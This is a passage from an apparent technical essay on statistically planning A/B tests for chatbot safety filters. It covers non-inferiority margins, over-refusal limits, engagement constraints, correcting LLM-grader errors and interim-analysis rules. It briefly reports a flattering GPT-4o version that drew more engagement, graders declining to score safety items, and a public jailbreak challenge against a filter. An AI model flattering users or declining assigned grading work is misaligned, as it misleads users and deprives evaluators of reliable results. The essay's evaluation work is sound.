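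The developer does have to divide β, the permitted miss rate for the whole decision, among the tests. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each constraint and the constraints are independent, it has about a 33% chance of passing five constraints and less than an 11% chance of passing ten. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that, with *G* constraints and one success criterion, the overall power is at least 1 − β if the developer designs each test for a miss rate of β/(*G* + 1).

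The running example has two constraints and an overall miss rate of 20%, so each test may miss 6.7% of the time and needs a power of 93.3%. In the sample size formula, the multiplier of 2.487 standard errors becomes 3.146. The requirements (for invented figures and one harmless request per conversation) are:

| Test | Conversations per arm at 80% power | Conversations per arm at 93.3% power |
|---|---|---|
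| Unsafe replies fall by more than 20% (true fall 40%) | 383,000 | 613,000 |
| Refusals rise by less than 0.1 points (true rise zero) | 122,000 | 196,000 |
| Task completion falls by less than 0.5 points (true fall zero) | 79,000 | 127,000 |

The test must meet the largest sample-size requirement, so the developer needs 613,000 conversations per arm. If heavy users make conversations less independent, the earlier multiplier of 1.6 raises this to about 980,000. With ten constraints, the developer would need about 866,000 independent conversations per arm, a smaller increase than one might expect.

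With 613,000 conversations per arm, the developer can expect at least 80% power for a filter that cuts unsafe replies by 40%, as long as it raises refusals by no more than about 0.04 points and lowers completion by no more than about 0.27 points. A filter with no side effects would need fewer conversations. With 383,000, it would pass both constraints almost every time, and the overall power would be close to 80%. Spotify assumes zero side effects when planning its guardrail tests, but that assumption doesn't suit a safety filter, which nearly always refuses some harmless requests.

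If the filter raises refusals by 0.06 points, it is only 0.04 points below the limit, and an A/B test would need about 1.26 million requests per arm to give it a 93.3% chance of passing. If the developer instead runs both systems on the same harmless requests, as in a shadow deployment, about 50,000 requests are enough. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which applies non-inferiority tests to pairs of AI models, also accounts for the dependence between the two models' scores. A sensible plan for a filter would test refusals on matched requests and use the A/B test to measure completion and unsafe replies. The A/B test should still report refusals, since a shadow run does not capture users' second attempts.

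Spotify's ban on any significant worsening also needs changing for safety filters. In a test with 5 million requests per arm, a rise of 0.06 points would have a confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.07. The filter would pass the non-inferiority test because the whole interval is below the 0.1 margin, but it would fail Spotify's rule because the whole interval is above zero. With enough data, every filter that blocks anything harmless would fail. For a metric that the developer expects to worsen, the margin alone should decide whether the filter passes. The ban makes more sense for metrics that the filter shouldn't affect, such as crashes, and it can also reveal a margin that is too wide.

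### Choosing the margin

The European Medicines Agency requires companies to justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and states that no single rule can cover every case. A developer has the same problem, but it can start with what the loss means to users. At the running example's 200,000 conversations a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 200 more wrongly refused requests daily. Suppose past logs show that 120 of those users would get their answer by rewording the question and 80 would give up. The developer can then read a sample of similar refusals and decide whether preventing about 40 unsafe replies justifies 80 such failures a day, though reasonable people may disagree about the answer.

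Past practice is a weaker guide. *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis*, a trial protocol, sets a margin of 0.6 on a score of disease activity. Three earlier trials had used 0.6 without clearly explaining why. The protocol also justifies 0.6 as the score's measurement error and as half of the drug's 1.2-point benefit over placebo. The placebo comparison is the better reason because measurement error describes how unreliable one patient's score is, and an average loss of 0.6 across many patients may still matter to them.

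Past variation in a chatbot's metrics does not show that a loss is acceptable. If task completion moves by a full point between weekdays and weekends, a loss of half a point would still leave extra tasks unfinished, even if nobody noticed it. Past variation is useful for calculating how much data the test needs and for rejecting a margin too small for any feasible test to confirm.

According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators in the United States and Europe work with two limits. One preserves part of the existing drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest difference that matters clinically. American regulators advise using the narrower of the two.

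This method is useful when a developer wants to replace a safeguard with a cheaper one. Suppose that 80 of every 100,000 conversations would contain an unsafe reply without any filter, and that the existing filter reduces this to 50. Preserving half of that benefit would allow the cheaper filter up to 65, a margin of 15. But if the developer considers 5 more unsafe replies per 100,000 a serious loss, the margin has to be 5.

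A narrower margin requires a much larger test. At 80% power, a margin of 15 needs about 275,000 conversations per arm, and a margin of 5 needs about 2.5 million. Researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials, and developers are tempted to do the same. Readers should therefore check that a plan justifies its margin by something other than the size of the test.

The margin also depends on the baseline rate. A rise of 0.1 percentage points means a tenth more refusals if the baseline rate is 1%, but a third more if it is 0.3%. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) argues for this reason that a single margin is insufficient, and proposes that researchers set a margin in advance for every possible control-group rate. The developer in the running example could register a limit of 0.07 points if the baseline arm refuses 0.5%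 of harmless requests, 0.10 if it refuses 1%, and 0.14 if it refuses 2%. These limits grow with the square root of the baseline rate, so the required sample size stays about the same.

### Limits for particular groups

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, like the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, raised refusals much more in one subject than in general traffic. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise in general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, a science test, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. If chemistry made up 1% of the running example's traffic, a 3.4-point rise there would add only 0.034 points to the overall refusal rate, so the filter could pass while nearly doubling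 refusals in chemistry.

The plan therefore needs separate limits for groups that the filter is likely to affect, such as speakers of languages with little training data or people who ask about medicine. These limits have to be looser because the groups are smaller. A language with 2% of the traffic would have about 12,000 requests per arm, too few to confirm a limit of 0.1 points but enough for a limit of 0.5 points. A filter with no side effects would meet the 0.5-point limit about 99% of the time for one such language, and would meet all ten limits about 90% of the time if there were ten. A language with far fewer users needs matched requests or a purpose-built test set.

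Some failures are bad enough that no improvement elsewhere should compensate for them. A developer might decide that the filter must never block someone who asks what to do after an overdose. No statistical test can prove that this will never happen, so the plan needs a limit that can be checked. The developer could write 500 such requests and require the candidate to answer all of them, which by the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.6% on requests of that kind. The plan's rules for stopping early could also include pausing the candidate after one confirmed case in live traffic.

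Separate limits are a rather crude way to trade ordinary refusals, delays and unfinished tasks against safety. A filter that prevented 90% of unsafe replies but raised refusals by 0.12 points would fail, while one that prevented 40% and raised them by 0.04 would usually pass. Combining all the outcomes into one weighted score would avoid this, but Schultzberg and colleagues note that companies usually need long research and broad internal agreement to design such a score, and that people find a complicated one hard to interpret. A simpler remedy is to register a second pair of thresholds, such as a refusal limit of 0.2 points that applies only if the developer can show that unsafe replies fell by more than 60%.

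### Small losses add up

Each launch in a series can satisfy its constraints while the product gets steadily worse. Suppose the developer launches 12 safety changes in a year, and each one raises the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points and lowers the completion rate by 0.2. With 613,000 conversations per arm, each change would pass the refusal test about 86% of the time and the completion test almost always. If all 12 launch, the refusal rate will rise from 1.0% to 1.6% and the completion rate will fall from 80% to 77.6%, a decline the developer would not have approved as a single change.

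If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and researchers then test drug C only against drug B, the losses can accumulate unnoticed. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern about heart stents and valves, because manufacturers often test a new generation only against an earlier one. Some of those trials allowed more than a 50% relative increase in bad outcomes. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends preventing bio-creep by basing margins at least partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

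A developer can similarly set a cumulative budget by choosing a reference version, such as the system on 1 January, and allowing refusals to rise by at most 0.3 points above it over the year, however many changes it launches. In the example, the seventh launch would exceed the budget, so the team would first have to reduce refusals somewhere else, perhaps with a more precise filter like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

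The simplest way to track the budget is to add up the estimated rises from the A/B tests. After 12 tests, the total would be accurate to within about 0.1 points, which is tolerable, but it would be too low on average because a change is more likely to launch if chance lowers its measured rise. In the example, the total would be about 0.55 points instead of 0.60. Adding up the upper confidence limits would avoid this bias, but it would use up the whole budget after about four launches.

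A direct comparison with the reference is better. The developer can keep the January filters, run them silently on a sample of today's harmless requests, and count how many of the current refusals the old filters would have allowed. No user has to stay on an old and less safe system. This works less well for retrained models, because the developer has to replay whole replies. It also can't measure completion, which can only be measured directly with a long-term holdback.

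### Can engagement be a constraint?

The hardest dispute is about whether a company may hold back a safety change because it reduces product use or revenue. Facebook faced this choice in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook's engineers then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would rate bad and to show them lower in the news feed.

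In early tests, the algorithm reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watch the number of these visits, which the company calls "sessions". According to an internal summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried something else. In a second experiment, the algorithm covered more posts but demoted them less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change.

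A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over the decisions. The article doesn't say how much sessions fell or how much the feed improved. If sessions fell by 5% and the stronger algorithm was only slightly better, choosing the weaker one may have been sensible. If they fell by 0.1% and it was much better, the company gave up a large benefit to avoid a small drop in sessions. Outsiders could have judged which was closer to the truth if they had known the limit on sessions and when Facebook had set it.

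There are good arguments for including engagement. People who leave a product lose its safeguards and may move to a competitor with fewer. A fall in use can also reveal a fault that the other metrics miss, such as a filter that slows replies. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a summary of its method for engineers, explains that the company tests certain critical business metrics for deterioration in every experiment. If a plan leaves out money, executives will probably consider it anyway, and a written limit at least lets people see how much safety the company was willing to give up for it.

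The main argument against limiting the drop in engagement is that some harms work by increasing engagement. People returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a successful fix would probably reduce their visits. An engagement limit would tend to block effective fixes and allow ineffective ones, as TikTok's alleged limit on the fall in teenagers' use would have done. Users also bear the harm while the company keeps the revenue. With over-refusal, by contrast, users as a group both gain the protection and put up with the unnecessary refusals.

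Large samples make the problem worse if the company's rule is that engagement must not fall by a statistically significant amount. Suppose 10 million people in each arm open an app five times a day on average, with a standard deviation of five. A fall of 0.1% would be statistically significant about seven times in ten. Under this rule, a team would abandon safety changes over differences that no user could notice.

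The tolerable regression depends largely on how common the harm is. In the running example, the filter should stop 20 unsafe replies in every 100,000 conversations. Even if each of those replies went to a different heavy user who then left, removing 22 conversations, use would fall by only 0.44%. A 1% fall would have to come mostly from something else, probably wrongful refusals or slow replies, and the developer would be right to investigate before launching. But sycophancy or a feed designed to keep people scrolling affects a large share of all use. A fall in engagement there may be exactly what the change was meant to achieve, and treating it as damage assumes that the lost engagement was valuable.

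Engagement is a useful warning sign for filters against rare harms, but it shouldn't be a regression constraint on changes to features that keep people using the product. In both cases, the developer can more directly measure the burden on users with refusals, completed tasks and delays. If the company can't afford the loss of revenue, an executive can still decline to launch a change that has met all its criteria. The record should then state that the change passed, how much it improved safety, how much revenue the company expected to lose, and who made the decision.

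## How is harm counted when a model does the grading?

The sample sizes so far assume that every reply is correctly labeled safe or unsafe. The running example needs about 1.2 million conversations in all, which would take one person about ten working years to read at one minute each, and users may not want a stranger reading them. Developers therefore use a grader, usually a language model with written instructions, to label every conversation, and ask people to check a small sample.

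Williams and colleagues got all their labels from GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. They froze its instructions before using them, and they describe the resulting rates as the output of validated but possibly imperfect graders. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has measured rule-breaking content on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, every day for over a year. Labeling with a model was about 15 times faster than human review and more than 10 times cheaper.

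A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, which is separate from the statistical test's 5% false-positive rate. For both measures, whether a reply is truly unsafe is based on careful human judgement.

### Why false flags matter more than misses

Suppose the grader in the running example catches 90% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 safe ones. Per 100,000 conversations in the baseline arm, it catches 45 of the 50 unsafe ones and adds 20 false flags, for a total of 65. In the candidate arm it catches 27 of 30 and again adds 20, for a total of 47. The true reduction is 40%, but the measured one is 28%.

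The grader's misses don't change the measured reduction here. A grader that missed 10% of unsafe conversations and made no other mistakes would count 45 without the filter and 27 with it, which is still a 40% reduction. The false flags shrink the measured reduction because they appear equally in both arms and the filter can't prevent them.

The grader's errors also make the test much larger. The limit is 0.8 times the baseline's rate. With a perfect grader, the candidate's rate is 30 and the limit is 40, a gap of 10. With this grader, the rate is 47 and the limit is 52, a gap of 5. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample, and the false flags add noise, so the test needs about 2.2 million conversations per arm instead of 383,000.

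Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. They therefore tune the grader's instructions to minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

Overall agreement with human labellers hides this weakness. The grader in the example agrees with people on 99.975% of conversations, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.95%. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between a model and one human annotator on signs of psychological risk in chatbot replies. The researchers chose a sample with many positive cases, and they state that the figure doesn't describe accuracy in the whole population. In 100,000 conversations with 50 real cases, a grader that wrongly flagged even 1% of ordinary conversations would produce about 1,000 false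 flags.

Real graders may wrongly flag fewer replies than the invented one. A grader's false flags can't outnumber its total flags, so its false-flag rate can't exceed the harm rate it measures. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 replies per 100,000 that assisted with self-harm, so their grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 3.7 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the rate assumed here. The measured rate doesn't show how many such replies the grader missed.

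The same kind of grading error helps a developer stay within its regression limits, because it makes declines look smaller. Suppose a grader passes 90% of completed tasks but also 20% of unfinished ones. The measured change in the completion rate is then 0.7 times the true change, so a true fall of 0.7 percentage points is measured as 0.49, just inside the limit of 0.5. A developer that corrects its unsafe-reply counts but not its completion rates fixes only the error that worked against it.

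### Two ways to correct the count

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If *q* is the share of conversations that the grader flags, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, then

true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives (0.00065 − 0.0002) / (0.9 − 0.0002), or 50 per 100,000, in the baseline arm and 30 per 100,000 in the candidate arm. The developer doesn't need to know *s* to apply the 20% criterion, because dividing both arms' *q* − *f* by the same number doesn't change their ratio. It only has to check whether the candidate's *q* − *f* is below 0.8 times the baseline's.

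The correction removes the bias but leaves the noise from the false flags. If the developer knew *f* exactly, it would need about 677,000 conversations per arm. To estimate *f* well enough, people would have to label about 60,000 safe conversations, and the remaining uncertainty would still add about a tenth to the variance. It is much cheaper for people to read every conversation that the grader flags and throw out the false ones:

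| How the developer counts unsafe conversations (invented example, 80% power) | Conversations per arm | Conversations that people read |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect grader | 383,000 | none |
| Model flags, with people checking each one | 426,000 | about 480 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, *f* known | 677,000 | about 60,000, to estimate *f* |
| Raw model flags | 2.2 million | none |

Checking every flag raises the planned sample from 613,000 to about 682,000 conversations per arm at the 93.3% power that the launch rule requires, with about 760 flags to read. Checking every flag works only if the grader misses the same share of unsafe conversations in both arms.

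Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest report the raw figure and correct it only when the false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the running example, *f* is almost a third of the baseline's measured rate, so the developer would have to correct the figure under this rule.

The other main correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need *s* or *f*. People label a random sample of the conversations that the model has graded, and the developer subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its overall result:

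true rate ≈ *q* − average of (model's label − human label)

Suppose the model labels each task in one arm as completed or not completed, and marks 82.0% as completed. In a random sample of 5,000 tasks from that arm, the model marks 82.4% as completed and people mark 80.9%. The model's rate is 1.5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for the arm is 80.5%.

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction from the same labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human-labelled sample has a different proportion of actual positives from the test data, while Rogan–Gladen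 stays accurate as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. In a live test, the developer can avoid this bias by drawing the human-labelled sample from the test's own conversations, in both arms. If it only has an older labelled set, in which unsafe replies were probably much more common, it should use Rogan–Gladen.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from the human sample as well as from the test, and the former can be large. If the model and people disagree on 10% of tasks, confirming the 0.5-point limit on completion takes about 49,000 human labels per arm, even with unlimited model labels, compared with 79,000 without a model. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone, though one was on an easier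 benchmark.

When harm is rare, having people label a random sample of conversations is of little use. The grader in the example makes one mistake in every 4,000 conversations, so people would read thousands of safe, correctly labelled conversations for each mistake they found. Prediction-powered inference would need at least 241,000 human labels per arm to test the 20% criterion.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends sampling more of the cases that are likely to contain errors and correcting for that choice. Pinterest does something similar, picking content with a probability that rises with its views and risk score, and dividing each result by that probability. In the running example, about 55 of the 1.36 million unflagged conversations would be unsafe ones that the grader missed. Suppose a risk score placed 80% of them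 among the 12,000 riskiest conversations. People who read a random 3,000 of those 12,000 would find about 11 unsafe ones, and each would count as four. They would also have to read a few of the remaining conversations, because every conversation needs some chance of selection. If every conversation has that chance, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### A grader built from the same classifier as the filter

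The usual corrections assume that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the change being tested. This assumption fails badly if the developer builds the filter and the grader from the same classifier.

Suppose the classifier recognises only 20 of the 50 unsafe conversations per 100,000, and the filter blocks the 8 with the highest scores. The true reduction is 16%, which fails the criterion. A grader based on the same classifier counts 20 in the baseline arm and 12 in the candidate arm, a reduction of 40%. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the developer measures sensitivity on baseline traffic, because dividing both counts by 0.4 leaves the ratio unchanged. In the candidate arm, sensitivity has dropped to 12 out of 42, or 29%.

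Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, report a possible real case, also at Pinterest. To avoid running a language model on every experiment, the company estimates how common a type of content is from a cheaper machine-learning score, which it calibrates against language-model labels. In one experiment, the filters removed content with a high score, and the metric used the same score:

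| Content type | Reduction measured by the score | Reduction measured by language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Category 2 | 36.0% | 23.5% |

The researchers conclude that the two methods agree in sign and magnitude. Three of the score's four estimates lie within the language model's confidence intervals. The researchers say all four do, but the score put category 2 at 0.87% in the filtered arm, and the language model's interval was 0.91% to 1.11%. Shared error would explain why the score shows a larger effect both times, but so could chance, because neither gap is much bigger than the sampling error. In another experiment, which changed only a menu icon, neither method found a significant effect. Across about 300 audits, the score's interval contained the language model's estimate 92% of the time, but most experiments don't use the same score to filter and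 to measure.

The simplest protection is to use a grader whose design and training data differ from the filter's, and to have people look for unsafe replies that both missed.

### A candidate that writes differently

A filter leaves most replies unchanged, but a retrained model may apologise more, hedge more or write longer answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that such features sway models that grade safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites that paper's finding that apologetic language could flip a grader's safety preferences by up to 98%. That figure comes from graders comparing replies, so the effect may be smaller when a grader labels one reply at a time.

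Even a modest drop in the share of unsafe replies that the grader catches could let a useless change pass. Suppose a retrained model gives as many unsafe replies as the old one but words them more gently, so the grader catches 60% of them instead of 90%. After people remove the false flags, the counts are 45 per 100,000 for the old model and 30 for the new one. With 682,000 conversations per arm, this apparent 33% reduction would typically pass the 20% criterion.

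Schultzberg shows how grading errors can reverse the sign of a measured effect. In his example, a grader recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, and a candidate truly raises the share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%. If the grader recognises only 87% of the candidate's good replies, the test will show a fall of 0.25 points. A larger test would estimate this wrong result more precisely without correcting it. One known cause of such differences in grader accuracy is that models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is a reason for caution when a developer's own model grades its successor.

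*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an actual case in which a grader reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from a hard multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, so a good safety grader should distort the comparison less. With any grader, though, the human labels have to come from both arms of the test.

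Fiedler recommends publishing each model's value of *s* − *f*, known as Youden's index, and the difference between them. A large difference is a sign that one shared correction isn't adequate, but a shared correction can also fail when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the index showed no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. For rare harms, the count can also be badly wrong even when the index is high, as it is for the grader in the running example, at 0.90.

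The grader's error rates can differ between arms even if the wording doesn't change. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Suppose 30 of the 50 unsafe conversations involve violence, of which the grader catches 95%, and 20 involve bad financial advice, of which it catches half. A filter that stops 20 of the violent conversations reduces harm by 40%, but the measured reduction is 49% because the filter removes the kind of harm the grader catches more often. The developer can fix this by correcting the count for each kind of harm separately.

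### A grader that changes or declines to answer

Companies that sell access to language models update them often, sometimes without changing the name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of models that score essays, compared five pairs of versions. The researchers had predicted that an update would change a grader's severity but not its agreement with human raters, at least not by much. In four of the five pairs, the agreement changed too. It rose slightly with one update of Claude Sonnet and fell by more with the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching from one version of Mistral Small to the next replaced 59% of the research proposals in the grader's top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

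A grader update during a live test affects both arms on the same day, so it is less dangerous than an update between two tests. But it still mixes two sets of error rates, and a correction based on the old ones will be wrong. The developer can store the conversations and grade them all at the end with one fixed version, in random order. If it has to grade during the test, it can use the check in *Who Drifted* (2026), where the grader regularly rescores some items from a fixed set with human labels. Since the items stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the grader.

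Graders also sometimes refuse to grade. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration of its first filter, and 339 people who passed at least one of its eight questions made more than 300,000 attempts in a week. A copy of Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether the submitted answer gave enough detail to count as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this grader declined about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader.

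That was a small problem for the demonstration, because most users ran the grader again and Anthropic regraded the two who had come closest to finishing. It could be a large problem for a live test of a rare harm. In the running example, only 0.05% of baseline conversations are unsafe, so changing 0.26% of the labels could hide the intervention's effect. Ordinary traffic should cause far fewer refusals than a contest about chemical weapons, but a grader is most likely to refuse to grade the conversations that matter most.

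A grader's refusals to score are easy to overlook. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, says that Claude, the grader, declined to score two of six safety questions for every model under test. The average was still calculated, but from only four questions. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one grader declined a quarter of the items in one task, and another declined none of them. Rewording the instructions could also change whether a grader answered. The paper therefore recommends reporting the worst case along with the usual estimate.

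Suppose people confirm 307 unsafe conversations in the baseline arm and 184 in the candidate arm, a 40% reduction, and the grader has declined to label 70 other conversations in each arm. If all the unlabeled conversations in the candidate arm were unsafe and none in the baseline arm were, the reduction would be only 17%. In the opposite case it would be 51%. The 140 missing labels, out of 1.36 million, could decide the test, so people should read all 140 conversations.

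### When a model stands in for the user

Reading a reply is usually enough to determine whether it is unsafe. It is harder to judge from the transcript whether users got what they came for, so a model that grades task completion is predicting whether they did.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, sets two conditions for using a model's predictions in place of human outcomes. The first, surrogacy, requires that users with the same characteristics and the same model prediction have the same expected outcome whichever arm they are in. A filter that made answers vaguer but kept them polite would break this condition if the grader marked them as complete while users gave up. The second, comparability, requires the relationship between predictions and human outcomes to be the same in the new test as in the past data used for calibration.

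Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, give the mathematics and a test on the Upworthy headline experiments. A model's raw predictions of how many people would click recovered only 39% of the true effect. Calibrating them with a straight-line formula still left the estimate 3.8 standard errors from the human result. More flexible machine-learning methods closed the gap. The researchers also found that averaging several predictions per person reduces bias and noise.

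Past data can show that surrogacy fails. The developer calibrates the model's predictions on some human outcomes, then checks on other data whether the average error is zero in each arm. Passing this check doesn't prove that surrogacy will hold for a new kind of change, and Spotify notes that the method is weakest where it would save the most work. Headlines are also close to the ideal case for the method, since a model has read a great many of them.

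Surrogacy can fail for unsafe replies too, even if the grader's error rates are the same in both arms. In the running example, 45 of the baseline's 65 flags (69%) are correct, but only 27 of the candidate's 47 (57%). If the developer multiplied both counts by the pooled average of 64%, it would get the same misleading 28% reduction as from the raw counts. To measure completion, the developer should ask a random sample of users in both arms whether they got what they needed, and use the answers to correct the grader's labels separately in each arm.

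### What to register about the grader

The plan should name the grader's exact model version, its full instructions and settings, and the method of correction, so that the developer can't choose a grader after seeing the results. It should also state when grading will happen and who will read any conversations the grader declines to grade.

The plan needs to state how many conversations people will label and how those will be chosen. In the running example, people could label all of the roughly 760 flagged conversations, 3,000 of the riskiest unflagged ones and 1,000 of the rest, with the probability of selection recorded for each. Dobi and colleagues validate their grader against the majority vote of three people. If each labeller were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time, though people tend to make the same mistakes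 on borderline cases.

The labellers shouldn't know which arm a conversation came from or what the grader decided. Blinding them is hard because a filter usually shows a standard message when it blocks a reply, and labellers who see that message can tell which arm the conversation came from. Before labelling, the developer can replace all refusals in both arms with the same neutral marker.

The plan should set a minimum sensitivity for the grader, meaning the share of unsafe replies it catches, and void the test if the grader falls below it in either arm. Overall agreement is the wrong measure for a rare harm. The developer might require the grader to catch more than 80% of unsafe replies. If the grader actually catches 90%, showing that it meets this requirement takes about 85 unsafe replies from each system, identified by people without the grader's help. Live traffic will supply too few,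 so most will have to come from running both systems on hard prompts. Those replies may be easier or harder to grade than ones from real conversations. The developer should finish this check before anyone compares the arms.

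## When may the team look at the results, and when must it stop?

The sample sizes so far assume that the developer analyses the results once, after collecting all 613,000 conversations per arm. Somebody will want to look earlier, to see whether the filter works or is hurting anyone. Every early look that could end the test raises the chance of a false success, so the plan has to specify when people may look and how much evidence is enough to end the test.

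### How repeated looks create false successes

If researchers run an ordinary two-sided 5% test several times as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises with each look. For two equally good treatments, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) puts that chance at 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 53% with a thousand. With unlimited looks it is 100%. For one-sided 5% tests, as in the running example, five looks give about 13%.

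Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at one growing data set, because the looks share most of their data, but early estimates still vary widely. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. With 143 patients per arm, treatment had succeeded for 45 in one arm and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but with many more people enrolled it was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

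A Bayesian dashboard, which shows the probability that the candidate is better, doesn't by itself avoid the problem of peeking. Spotify showed in September 2026 that stopping when this probability passes 95% produces as many false positives as ordinary peeking if the software starts with no assumptions about likely effects, which is the usual default.

### Why nobody can forbid looking

If the team chose the simplest remedy and hid all results until the end, a bug that raised refusals from 1% to 3% would go unnoticed until the developer in the running example had wrongly turned away more than 12,000 harmless requests. Pocock wrote that cancer researchers generally considered it unethical to wait for every patient's result before drawing any conclusion. In his survey, 33 of 40 trials had analysed their results early, but of the 38 trials for which he had an answer about stopping rules, 22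 had no such rule.

Medical researchers usually limit who sees interim results. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes a monitoring board of three to nine outside experts who see the results by arm and recommend whether to continue, while the people running the trial stay blind to them. Pocock's practical reason for this secrecy was that doctors who see a promising but inconclusive difference may change how they treat later patients. A chatbot team that sees its filter doing slightly worse may likewise be tempted to adjust it halfway through the test. The developer could let two or three people from outside the filter's team see the comparison, and show everyone else only fault alarms and totals combined across arms.

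### Fixing the number of looks in advance

A group-sequential design divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate among a planned number of looks. Its thresholds are z-scores, which measure how many standard errors the estimate lies from the null value. A single one-sided test at 5% needs a z-score of 1.645, and when there are several looks, each look needs a higher one.

Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls with the square root of the amount of data. With five looks, their threshold at look *k* is 1.751 × √(5/*k*):

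| Look | Share of the data | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | O'Brien–Fleming as a one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.12 | 3.92 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.12 | 2.77 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.12 | 2.26 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.12 | 1.96 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.12 | 1.75 | 0.040 |

The thresholds in either column keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock's make it easier to stop at the first three looks, but a test that runs to the end faces a threshold much higher than 1.645 and needs about 20% more data to keep its power. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock later recommended against his own procedure.

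O'Brien and Fleming's rule reduces power much less. In the running example, it lowers the power of the unsafe-reply test from 93.3% to about 92%, and about 4% more conversations would restore the lost power. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a similarly small increase in sample size with one early look, which raised the maximum from 500 per arm to between 502 and 519.

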